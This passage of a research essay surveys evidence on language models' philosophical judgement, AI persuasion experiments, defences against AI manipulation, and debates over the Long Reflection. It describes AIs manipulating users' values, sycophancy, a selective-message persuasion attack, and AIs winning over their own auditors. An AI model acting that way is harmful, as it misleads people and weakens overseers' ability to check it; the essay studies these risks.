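| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | – | 0.173 |

The uncertainty on each figure is roughly 0.02, so the order of the top three means little, but the overall trend is clear. GPT-3.5 Turbo was barely better than chance, and GPT-5 made about half as much error. Models with more general ability also tended to be better judges of philosophical arguments, so philosophical ability has improved as other abilities have.

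A second result fits Dai's prediction better. Developers have made rapid progress in mathematics and programming by training models to reason before they answer, but reasoning made little difference to how well models judged arguments. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn to reason mainly on problems with easily checked answers, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy. They did not test this explanation, and they could compare only models that come both with and without reasoning. That excluded o3 and o3-pro, which always reason before they answer and were near the top of the ranking.

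If the guess is right, the gap could widen as companies use more computing power to let models think for longer. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026), an essay published by Forethought, explains how. Early reasoning models apparently stopped improving once they thought for longer than they had during training. Some newer ones keep improving far beyond that point, so a company can use enormous computing power on one important problem without having trained the model on many problems of that size. Tillman expects this to work best where a model can easily recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or hacking, but thinks it will probably spread to other fields as models learn to notice finer differences in quality. Until then, a model that cannot tell a slightly better argument from a slightly worse one would gain little from thinking about ethics for a thousand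 times longer.

The ranking has some weaknesses as a measure of philosophical ability. The models' critiques were disproportionately weak, and the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising a writing style. The table also shows how closely models agree with one careful person. Its newest models date from August 2025. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes using the dataset later with open models from the Gemma and Qwen families, but these researchers had to write their own instructions because the originals were not public, so the scores are not comparable. Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for the leading models of 2026.

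### Finding counterexamples

Philosophers also have to think of objections and respond to them. In his 2019 model of philosophical reasoning, Dai expected proposing arguments to be much harder for machines than evaluating them. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested both abilities with a game that philosophy students play.

One experiment started with simple definitions of 20 concepts. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 looked for a counterexample to each definition, another copy repaired the definition, and they repeated this for ten rounds. For example, one definition of a game was an activity done for fun. The model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't having fun but is still playing a game. All five human raters accepted this counterexample.

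The raters were the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy. They judged 60 counterexamples from the first half of the game and on average accepted 32 per cent, while Opus accepted 60 per cent of the same set. Of the 180 human judgements on counterexamples that Opus accepted, 96 were rejections. So a developer who rewarded a model whenever Opus approved would often reward it for counterexamples that people reject.

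The human raters also disagreed with each other. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of humans scored between 0.10 and 0.38, and Opus paired with individual humans scored between 0.23 and 0.46. So although Opus was much more lenient than the humans, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. One dispute was over whether children's make-believe is a game if it has no fixed rules. Opus answered that it is, appealing to developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five humans disagreed.

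In another experiment, three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds. By Opus's ratings, the definitions stopped getting more accurate after about two rounds, although their average length grew from 11 words to 95 as the models added special cases. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 per cent to 9 per cent.

In the ten-round games, the models kept revising their accounts of some concepts. The requirement that an expert understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times in each game. Dai had compared philosophers to a machine that revises its answer until it settles on the right one, but these models showed little sign of settling on an answer.

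However, nobody asked humans to do the same exercise for 50 quick rounds, and they might not have done any better. Philosophers who have improved definitions this way usually took years. Some philosophers, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, have also doubted that a word like "game" has an exact definition.

### What a good score shows

Tests of moral reasoning give mixed results. *MoReBench* (2025) has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 human-written criteria for grading a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. Leading models had shortcomings that their scores on other reasoning tests did not easily predict, which is roughly what Dai would expect. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) finds that even some smaller models do well when researchers use better methods to draw out their abilities. If so, part of the problem is how people question the models, as Dai feared in 2023.

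Examiners can avoid some disagreements by giving the model a theory to work with. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand theories about the nature of law and can apply them in legal reasoning. People who disagree about which theory is right may still agree on what each one implies for a case. Applying a given theory is a useful skill, but an AI that advises people on their hardest questions would also have to choose between theories.

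Comparing a model's choice with expert opinion does not work well either. If 60 per cent of philosophers hold one view and 40 per cent hold the other, a model that repeats the majority view scores higher than one that discovers that the minority is right. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) points out that language models mostly reflect the spread of views in their training text. A model's agreement with experts may therefore show only that the experts' views were in that text.

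Ordinary readers are even less reliable judges. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites a 2025 finding that people can perceive about as much moral expertise in a language model as in an expert ethicist. According to the research review *From Text to Discovery* (2026), language models can imitate philosophical reasoning convincingly, especially to non-specialists, though professionals notice differences. These findings support Dai's worry about training models on users' approval.

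The evidence is thin. Models have clearly become better at judging arguments, and there is some sign that training on checkable problems helps less in philosophy than in mathematics. But nobody seems to have compared models' performance in the two fields on a common scale over several generations, so we can't say how large the gap is or whether it is growing.

### Judging an AI that is better than its judges

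Clay and Ontiveros are optimistic anyway. In a *Metaphilosophy* paper, they argue that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the arrival of writing did, and that philosophers have a duty to help develop such tools.

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who wrote Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, would go much further. He said on Forethought's podcast that the most likely route to a great future is to hand high-stakes decisions over to AI. He thinks that locking in present human values would be a catastrophe, and wants AIs that people can trust to reflect on moral philosophy. He would rather ask them to do what is objectively good than what humans would want on reflection. The second option is closer to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, but Adelstein expects both to lead to the same outcome.

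His impression is that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if people can't, he expects AIs to get closer to the right answers than humans do.

Adelstein's first plan is for philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, until some AIs are better than the philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. The plan relies on people usually being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, a reader can see how good Parfit is without being able to match him.

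The podcast's host, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that AIs could evaluate themselves as well as this plan requires. The counterexample game partly supports his doubt, because Opus accepted many of its own counterexamples that people rejected. A judge with that fault would reward the same fault in the next generation, and by then human philosophers might no longer be able to see the mistake. Adelstein accepts that the ability to recognise good philosophy might stop exceeding the ability to do it, but he would be surprised if this happened abruptly.

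Carl Shulman, who earlier worked at the Singularity Institute, proposed a second plan. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases, and another might favor simple theories. The developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performer the philosophical questions.

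Suppose the AI that prefers simple theories wins. In ethics, it might adopt the simple rule that more total happiness is always better, and so accept Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion about enormous populations. An AI that gave more weight to intuitions might reject the rule because it leads to that conclusion. The winner's success at predicting experiments does not show that simplicity should count for more than intuition in ethics. Adelstein concedes that moral knowledge may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

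He would most trust answers that AIs with different training agree on. This is better than relying on a single AI, but, as Dai said of a similar idea in 2019, they could all fail in the same places. They might also never agree. Adelstein considers whether an ideal utilitarian and an ideal follower of Immanuel Kant, who held that some acts are wrong whatever their results, could be equally good philosophers and still reach different conclusions. He thinks this is far from obvious, because people who are competent enough in biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and ethics may be similar, though biologists could check their reasoning against fossils and living species.

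Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed what happens if people train AIs to avoid moral conclusions that seem weird. This would remove some real errors, but it could lock in mediocre values, since a correct conclusion may seem weird at first. Many people grading moral arguments in 1700 would probably have marked down an argument for abolishing slavery. The same difficulty affects another question from the episode, whether people should be able to take back decisions they have handed to AIs. This would let people correct a bad AI philosopher, but they might also overrule a good one because they disliked its conclusions.

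## How did the concern return in work on AI and human reasoning?

Until 2018, Dai had mostly asked whether an AI could do philosophy well. In two posts that December, he turned to the judgment of the people the AI would serve. If humans judge badly in unfamiliar conditions, an AI that faithfully follows their wishes will also act on their mistakes, and it may cause some of those mistakes itself. The first post was *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, dated 13 December (LessWrong, 2018), and the second was *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*.

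### Humans outside familiar territory

Dai thought that many AI safety problems have counterparts in humans, including distributional shift (trouble in unfamiliar situations) and adversarial examples (inputs chosen to make a model fail). For example, tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a program classify it as a dog. Evolution and upbringing shaped human values in a limited range of situations, so Dai expected those values to have both weaknesses. He concluded that AI designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe.

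Cousin_it, who had debated Friendly AI with Dai in 2013, thought that reflection was the danger and gut feelings were the safeguard. Someone following a grand theory of society might conclude that a whole class of people should be killed, but would feel in their gut that this was wrong. Dai answered with the example of a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident. He asked whether it is all right to shut the game down, whether saving it first helps if nobody ever means to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies. Gut feelings give little guidance here, and leaving the game running is not necessarily safe, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

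One reader tried a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and experience. Dai imagined two creatures on separate computers with no connection except that one can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. The principle seems to allow this, because the attacker never had access to the other creature's knowledge and so would lose none. Dai later suggested treating intuition and explicit reasoning as checks on each other. But both can err in the same direction, especially when people want to believe something. He thought Nazism and cults might be cases where human persuaders got past both checks.

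### How an obedient AI could corrupt its users

The accidental version needs no bad intentions on anyone's part:

1. An AI gives its users new powers and options faster than their moral habits can adjust.
2. In these new situations their judgements become close to random, although they may feel as sure as ever.
3. The AI tries to find out what they want most by searching for whatever they respond to most strongly. A powerful search will turn up things that get the response without deserving it, such as an irresistible game or a moral argument that is wrong but extremely convincing.
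4. The users adopt the new value, and the AI obediently acts on it.

Users may even start the process themselves, by asking a helpful AI for the best arguments on a moral question.

Someone could also do this on purpose. If many people have powerful AIs, each has a reason to use theirs to change other people's values. Dai thought attackers would have a built-in advantage, because they can easily check whether the target now accepts the value or behaves as they want, and an AI can learn from that feedback. Defenders have no such test, because nobody knows exactly how to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

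People with simple, settled values would have another advantage. In an exchange headed *What does it mean for human values to be vulnerable to adversarial examples?*, Dai pointed out that people who think they need no further moral development can tell their AIs to block any message that might change their minds. Dai could not do this because he was unsure of his values and wanted to keep learning from others.

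Dai's critic asked what it could mean for values to be mistaken. An image classifier is wrong when its label differs from the one people would give, but there seems to be nothing outside a person's values to check them against. One answer is that values are mistaken when they differ from what the person would endorse after thinking carefully in good conditions. The critic also expected a superintelligent AI to foresee the problem, since Dai had. Dai replied that other users might not care about it, and that under some alignment schemes their AIs would care no more than they did.

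Shah apparently thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth, and such reasoning has worked far from the environment humans evolved in. The adversarial examples that fool image programs, by contrast, are very close to their training images. This is the best reply to Dai's 2018 posts. Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answers, given enough time and friendly company, but he doubted that it would hold up against an AI searching for arguments that defeat it.

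A commenter who was apparently Christiano accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, but asked what else the analogy added. Dai said the analogy had changed his estimate of how much people can be trusted. He had thought of human errors as something like software bugs that appear in rare cases. Now he suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and badly everywhere around it. No one in the thread, including Dai, had a measurement of the region's size.

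Dai himself proposed giving an AI an ultimate goal that refers to idealised humans, such as software copies of people living in safe and familiar virtual surroundings. Working out what these idealised humans would want would take too much computing at first, so the AI would temporarily learn from real people. If the real people's values became corrupted, the AI might later be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work from the ultimate goal.

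Shah hoped instead that developers could train the people who supervise AIs not to have these weaknesses. Christiano replied that this covers only half the problem, because trained supervisors can help build a trustworthy AI but can't replace the public who will use it. For the public, he suggested studying how values become corrupted, building AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and setting safer defaults on technologies that could manipulate them.

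### What the persuasion experiments found

Dai later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he would love to see research into "human safety problems", including evidence of how serious they are. Some of the strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

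In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Participants were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

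| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching did not clearly make debaters more persuasive, though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written in their place. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 individual humans did better than the AI average.

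The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in their effects. The researchers cannot say why the number of claims matters. A longer list might contain the one argument a person responds to, or it might make the case look strong.

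In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI increased it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, gives the difference as 10.8 pence, the figure in the paper's June version.

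Most of the change did not last. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect after about four and a half months. These results are reassuring about single conversations. They are less informative about Dai's first problem, in which people live with an AI and consult it constantly, because the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The experiments also concerned public policy and a small gift, so they do not show how easily an AI could change someone's moral outlook.

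### Being persuaded and being misled

The main results in the table measure persuasion, which can happen without anyone being misled. A person whose agreement with a policy rises from 40 to 55 has been misled only if what persuaded her was false, or was true but selected to give a false picture. The results are therefore compatible with the AI having left people better informed.

But people in the experiments were poor at noticing when a persuader was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

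Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, describes a study by a large international group that used questions with known answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at leading people to correct answers and also at leading them to false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues cite similar results in which AIs talked some people out of conspiracy theories and others into them. The same skill seems to work for both true and false claims, and its effect depends on who uses it and for what. A change of mind after talking to an AI is therefore not always damage.

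An AI may also mislead people when nobody has asked it to persuade. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, closely fits Dai's accidental case because the AI misleads users as a side effect of pleasing them. Dai worries that AIs could slow philosophy in absolute terms by producing plausible arguments and convincing people that their own bad ideas are good. He links this to reports of sycophancy and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that chatbots seem to encourage. These reports show that some people are affected, but not how often this happens or whether careful thinkers are at risk.

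The evidence on reliance is more reassuring. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Cognition* by Landes, Francis and Everett, whose title says that people defer to AI moral advice, "but not blindly". Another paper they cite found that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. They also note that ordinary conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views, even when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade. People seem to keep some of their own judgement, but are swayed a little by an adviser they did not think of as a persuader.

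### Does the defence require metaphilosophy?

Dai wrote on LessWrong that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. A filter that removes bad arguments and lets good ones through can look up the facts an argument depends on, but to assess arguments about what people ought to value, it would need a way to determine which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions. How to do that is an open question in metaphilosophy, and Dai thought answering it might take at least several decades, judging by progress in comparable fields such as metaethics.

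Several simpler defences would stop a good deal of manipulation. Software can already check sources at scale. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to pick out factual claims from persuaders' messages and check them by searching the web, and a browser or messaging app could presumably do something similar for its users. This would catch invented statistics, but it would miss a one-sided selection of true facts, or a moral argument that goes wrong at a step no source covers.

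Limits on use would help too. The slowed-down AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater, so limiting the length and speed of messages could remove much of the AI's advantage in a single conversation, though it would not stop a campaign from holding a million conversations at once. Labels look less promising, since earlier research did not find that marking a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive.

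A person could also consult AI advisers on both sides of a question, each set up to expose the other's misleading arguments. This works best when the advisers are independent. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if rival campaigns use the same few models, power may pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. A person who hears two excellent cases about the moral status of animals also still has to judge between them.

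The crudest defence is to shut out all unwelcome messages. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum described how AI could make this easy for strict religious parents by providing thousands of engaging novels that reflect their values and a first-rate mathematics tutor that never mentions evolution. This would protect the children from outside manipulation, but it would also cut them off from nearly everything else that might change their minds.

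Christiano outlined a better version of filtering in a long exchange with Dai. Strangers would have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability before they could reach someone, and would lose money if their messages proved harmful. Automated systems would read each message first and explain its probable effect. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes an AI about as much ability as finding one, because if an attacker can predict that a message will push someone into a mistake, an equally capable defender can predict it too and make allowances. He compared the problem to computer security, and thought it might be too hard for civilisation to cope with but not especially hard in principle.

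Dai asked how the defender would recognise an attack that looks like a normal conversation about ethics. Christiano considered an attacker whose AI generates several things a person might naturally say and sends the one that best supports the attacker's view. He expected the defender to notice, after a few messages, that the errors all favoured the same view.

As an example of when this works, suppose honest people's messages support a certain moral view half the time, and the attacker's AI picks the best of four messages. The probability that at least one of the four supports the view is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 15/16. The probability of five supporting messages in a row is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 from an honest sender and (15/16)⁵ ≈ 0.72 from an attacker. The run is about 23 times as likely from an attacker, so the defender has good reason to be suspicious.

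Now suppose the view is correct and honest messages support it 90 per cent of the time. The probability of five supporting messages in a row is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 from an honest sender and almost 1 from an attacker. The run is only 1.7 times as likely under attack, so it is weak evidence of one. To tell these cases apart, the defender has to know how often honest discussion would favour the view, which is close to knowing how strong the arguments for it are.

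Christiano saw this difficulty. He thought it could arise only when the right conclusion depends on knowledge that other people have and the defender's AI lacks, or when people want the AI to defer to a discussion that includes others. Dai considers this normal in philosophy, since nobody can yet write down what good philosophers do. He also tried to design a filter, one that flags anything an uncorrupted acquaintance would be unlikely to say. But people who change their minds for good reasons would look corrupted. Their own AIs might warn them that an unusual opinion would get them blocked, and moral progress would then depend on which opinions the filters rated as likely.

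Christiano also suggested putting off hard moral questions until the most dangerous period is over, and meanwhile telling AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. This would avoid most of Dai's problem if people went along with it, but Christiano was unsure that they would stop arguing on the internet.

Metaphilosophy might not work as a defence even if somebody solved it. A critic told Dai that many people will judge any theory of good reasoning by whether it contradicts their existing beliefs. The critic argued that only persuasion tactics would change these people's minds, and that the same tactics could have convinced them of something else.

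On balance, Dai's claim is too strong for most of the manipulation people are likely to meet. Fraud, propaganda and high-pressure fundraising rely heavily on factual claims, pressure or volume, which source checks, liability and limits can deal with. His claim is much more convincing for arguments about ultimate values, where these defences mainly delay the manipulation.

### Tools for better reasoning

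Other researchers have tried to use AI to improve people's reasoning, as well as to protect that reasoning from AI. They often call this work AI for epistemics, meaning AI that helps people form accurate beliefs. Examples are Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas: Epistemics* (2024) and the later *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026). AI Impacts' 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy had a closely related aim.

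In *AI for Civilizational Sanity*, a Forethought podcast episode from April 2026, the researchers Rose Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt discuss whether language models are now good enough to make tools of this kind useful. One is reliability tracking, which might, for example, show readers how often a commentator's past predictions came true. Another is automated arms inspection, in which an AI checks that a country is keeping to a treaty without revealing the country's secrets to the other side. Forethought calls the larger hope a "Sensible Revolution", in which such tools start as aids for individuals and become a routine part of public life. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt also consider whether tools that help people coordinate would help them collude.

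These projects avoid the difficulty that has held Dai back by starting with questions that events or documents eventually answer. That makes them easier to build and test than a philosophically competent AI, and they could make leaders and voters noticeably less gullible. But a commentator's record on elections is little evidence about her views on the moral status of software, and no later event will show whether those views were right. Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted to work on the AIs directly as well. Of three approaches, the writer thought preparing AIs to reason about high-stakes philosophical questions had the greatest potential benefit but was the least tractable.

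### Who took the idea from Dai?

In 2018 Dai asked why he seemed to be the first to point out publicly that humans have safety problems like those of machine learning systems. One commenter replied that the subject needed more discussion but that he had seen it come up many times, for example in relation to Christiano's plans and the misuse of AI. Shah said he had applied the idea of distributional shift to human values in conversation before Dai's posts appeared, but that the posts had made him more willing to raise it in a podcast interview. Dai seems mostly to have clarified existing worries rather than discovered them.

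Dai's influence is sometimes explicit. One writer who set out the main arguments for working on AI safety told Dai that his ideas were the main but not the only inspiration for the argument about human safety problems. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum opens with Dai's prediction that people will be able to enter any conclusion and an audience, and get back the arguments most likely to convince that audience. Its writer suggests that many people already live in something like that world, and may be wise to ignore clever arguments and ask whom they can trust.

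LessWrong's index of posts on *Human-AI Safety* lists both of Dai's 2018 posts alongside newer work on manipulation by chatbots. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* has the most points, with 717, compared with 110 for *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. The index shows that readers see a connection, but it doesn't show that Lopez got the idea from Dai.

Forethought knows Dai's work, since its *Could AI help solve philosophy* is an interview with him that covers superpersuasion, but that does not mean its work on public reasoning came from his. When one participant in a LessWrong discussion said that Forethought was already more or less doing metaphilosophy, another replied that it was not doing what Dai means by the word. Dai's connection to AI Impacts' competition is just as weak. LessWrong lists the competition under the same heading as his posts, but the organisers could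 easily have thought of its subject without him.

Hackenburg and colleagues do not discuss Dai, and their persuasion experiments build instead on research into political campaigns, fundraising and earlier chatbots. But they share one of his worries, that AIs with bad objectives could win over the people whose job is to audit them.

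## Should humanity repair its own reasoning before it builds superintelligence?

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, posted on 24 July 2026, Dai concludes that if people judge badly in unfamiliar conditions and often can't tell good philosophy from bad, an AI that serves them faithfully will not be enough to make the future safe. He proposes that humanity spend a long time repairing its own flaws before it builds superintelligence or anything else as powerful, though he admits the repair may fail.

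### Why Dai wants more than a pause

Dai wanted a name for an idea that two existing proposals only partly cover. One is a pause in AI development. He asks how long it should last and what people should use it for. Presumably they would make AI safer, but he thinks the deeper problem is that humans aren't safe. He doesn't trust them to build the AI, supervise it or supply the values it serves.

A commenter replied that calls for a pause are vague on purpose, because people who disagree about the long-term solution can still campaign together for the time that every proposed solution needs. Dai accepted this and said he didn't mean to replace the term "AI pause" where it fits better.

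The other proposal is the Long Reflection, a long period in which humanity considers its values before making irreversible choices. Dai complains that this makes it sound as if people have only lacked time to think, and that once they have had it, or AIs have done the thinking for them, they can go ahead. He lists eight flaws:

1. People have no moral theory that works. Judging acts by their results, by rules or by the character of the person acting all leads to serious problems.
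2. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.
3. They don't realise how bad they are.
4. In practice, morality is partly a competition for status, and in most places careful thought loses.
5. Power and status, which one person gains at another's expense, are a huge part of what motivates people, but hardly anyone mentions this when planning for the long term.
6. People are easy to manipulate, and also lead themselves astray, through flattery, infatuation, hero worship or a plausible philosophy.
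7. They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to fix many of the other flaws even in principle.
8. They don't see how many flaws there are or how these connect, so they expect too much from partial solutions, such as an obedient AI or the right people winning the race to build it.

The flaws make each other harder to fix. Someone who doesn't know that she reasons badly has little motive to improve. If she tries anyway, her friends may not admire her for it, and nobody can tell her exactly what good philosophical reasoning consists of.

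Dai chose flaws that he thinks would be hard to fix even with AI assistance or more intelligent people. He was more optimistic in 2011, when he wanted to delay AI until a generation of geniuses had grown up. His main hope now rests on the progress humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made on these problems over a very long time. If humans preserve the conditions that made this progress possible, and give nobody the power to derail it permanently, he thinks they may one day be justified in reshaping the universe as they wish.

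### The Long Reflection and viatopia

William MacAskill described the Long Reflection in interviews in 2018, which MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He noted that Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, still defended slavery, and argued that people today are probably making equally bad mistakes. So before they settle other star systems or commit to one kind of civilisation, he thought they should reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero and then perhaps have ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable. For a species that might last billions of years, he compared this to spending a few minutes choosing a career.

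The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the idea part of a strategy in *The precipice* (2020), his book on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential. Humanity would first reach what he calls existential security, then hold the Long Reflection, and only then start to achieve its potential. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the reflection could be a public conversation lasting centuries, which people could join or ignore while they pursued other projects.

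Existential security means that existential risk "is low and stays low", in Ord's words, quoted in *What is existential security*. Even a small risk becomes large if it persists for long enough. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker reports Ord's estimates of the chance of extinction as 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for the twenty-first. Humanity's chance of surviving a reflection of 10,000 years would be 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) at the twentieth century's rate and about one in 80 million at this century's.

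MacAskill now favours a broader aim than the Long Reflection, which is one form it could take. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is heading for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Without that knowledge, a society can still pursue things that would help it on almost any view of the good, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

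MacAskill prefers this to designing a perfect society, because many of the utopias of earlier generations now look dreadful. He also thinks it isn't enough to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, because that gives people no way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down until they are wiser.

Dai disagrees with MacAskill's idea of viatopia mainly over timing, since MacAskill presents it as a vision for what comes after superintelligence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai also argued that people use moral views to compete for status but lose status by admitting it, so whoever plans a viatopia will probably ignore this competition. He thought this might remain true whatever advances people made in technology or philosophy.

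### Security first, or correction first?

In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said he agreed so much that he did not see the idea as an alternative to the Long Reflection. He read Dai's list as describing how people would have to change during a Long Reflection, and would add scientific knowledge of what humanity can achieve and which steps would be irreversible. He also shared Dai's reason for hope, and was wary of giving the process a formal structure because that might trap it.

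Dai was surprised, because the book had seemed much more optimistic. Ord answered that his views had sharpened rather than reversed, and that he had not explicitly thought about many of the flaws Dai described when he wrote it. Ord still wasn't fully convinced, partly because he was unsure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful statement. That is a fair complaint, since there is no other species to compare humans with. Dai usually compares humanity's progress in philosophy with its much faster progress in technology.

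Ord said he had meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, and thought MacAskill had too. In the meantime, people would develop narrower and safer tools, such as Wikipedia or programs that prove theorems. MacAskill's 2018 interviews don't fit Ord's reading very well. He spoke of people having "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", and discussed a world in which obedient AIs already ran the economy. Those AIs would supply moral arguments and humans would judge them. He thought it would be reckless to just tell the AIs to find out what was right and do it.

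Ord and Dai disagree about what humanity should do first. Ord would deal with the current dangers and build good defences against new ones before settling down to think. Dai thinks humanity can secure itself only once it has largely corrected its flaws. He argues that even if people had removed every other danger, those flaws could lead their thinking down a wrong path that they could never leave, or they could stop too early because they were too sure of their conclusions.

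Dai has the stronger argument on Ord's own definitions. Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so people whose reflection could go permanently wrong are not yet secure. Ord granted that "first eliminate all traps" was a simplification, but he expected the traps to move slowly enough for people to learn about and avoid them along the way, as they had over the last three thousand years. For most of that time, however, no single group could impose its mistakes on everyone.

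The order affects how people should pursue security. Suppose governments create a world authority that can inspect and shut down any large data centre. If security comes first, they can give it lasting powers now and leave the philosophy for later. If Dai is right, overconfident people who care a great deal about power will be designing it, so they need to keep it easy to change, even though that makes it weaker. Stocker had similarly argued that removing the risk from nuclear weapons might take a global government or a single dominant power, and whether to create either is the kind of decision the reflection is supposed to examine.

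But Dai can't leave security until last either. If the correction took three centuries and the risk stayed at Ord's estimate for this century, humanity would have only a 58 per cent chance of surviving. So both of them need people to reduce the most urgent risks early. They differ over how permanent the arrangements should be and when people can consider themselves safe.

### Would different reflections agree?

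A commenter who shared Dai's general outlook doubted that people should trust any process of reflection completely. Someone who decides to learn a great deal before judging ethical questions has to learn it in some order, and what she reads first will affect how she sees the rest. If she began with world history, she might end up disagreeing fiercely with a version of herself who began with Eastern philosophy, and making her far more intelligent would not show which order was fair.

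People's moral experience is also limited to situations they have lived through. A high-school student may be certain that she wants to be a doctor, train for ten years, and discover in her first month at work that she hates it. She can still change careers, but a civilisation that fills the universe with one kind of blissful matter can't reverse its choice.

Another commenter compared reflection to factorising a number hundreds of digits long. Someone might spend a century running the best program she can find, discover only the factors 2 and 7, and wrongly conclude that there are no others. A hint about another factor would correct her. But a hypnotist could also convince her that the answer is 2 × 2, so she needs a way to accept helpful information and reject harmful information. The reply was that a number's factors don't depend on what anyone believes, whereas a person's true values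 may just be the ones she reaches by a process she endorses.

Conditions during the reflection would also affect its result. A commenter on *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* observed that many altruists form their convictions out of a kind of desperation about the state of the world. A society that had already dealt with its emergencies would produce fewer such altruists, and their absence could change what everyone else concluded.

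This is a serious objection to all these proposals, and to any plan for AIs to reflect on humanity's behalf. People who might reach the wrong answer should be especially reluctant to act on it permanently, so the objection does not justify hurrying. It is a bigger problem for Dai's end point, because if equally careful processes disagree, it is hard to say when humanity would be entitled to reshape the universe. A reader asked how anyone would know that humans had become safe, and one commenter took the answer to be "never", which would make the plan unworkable.

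Dai thinks it plausible, though far from certain, that enough competent reflection would eventually settle such questions. He wants to find out before anyone makes an irreversible choice based on what they think their values are.

### What has made people better?

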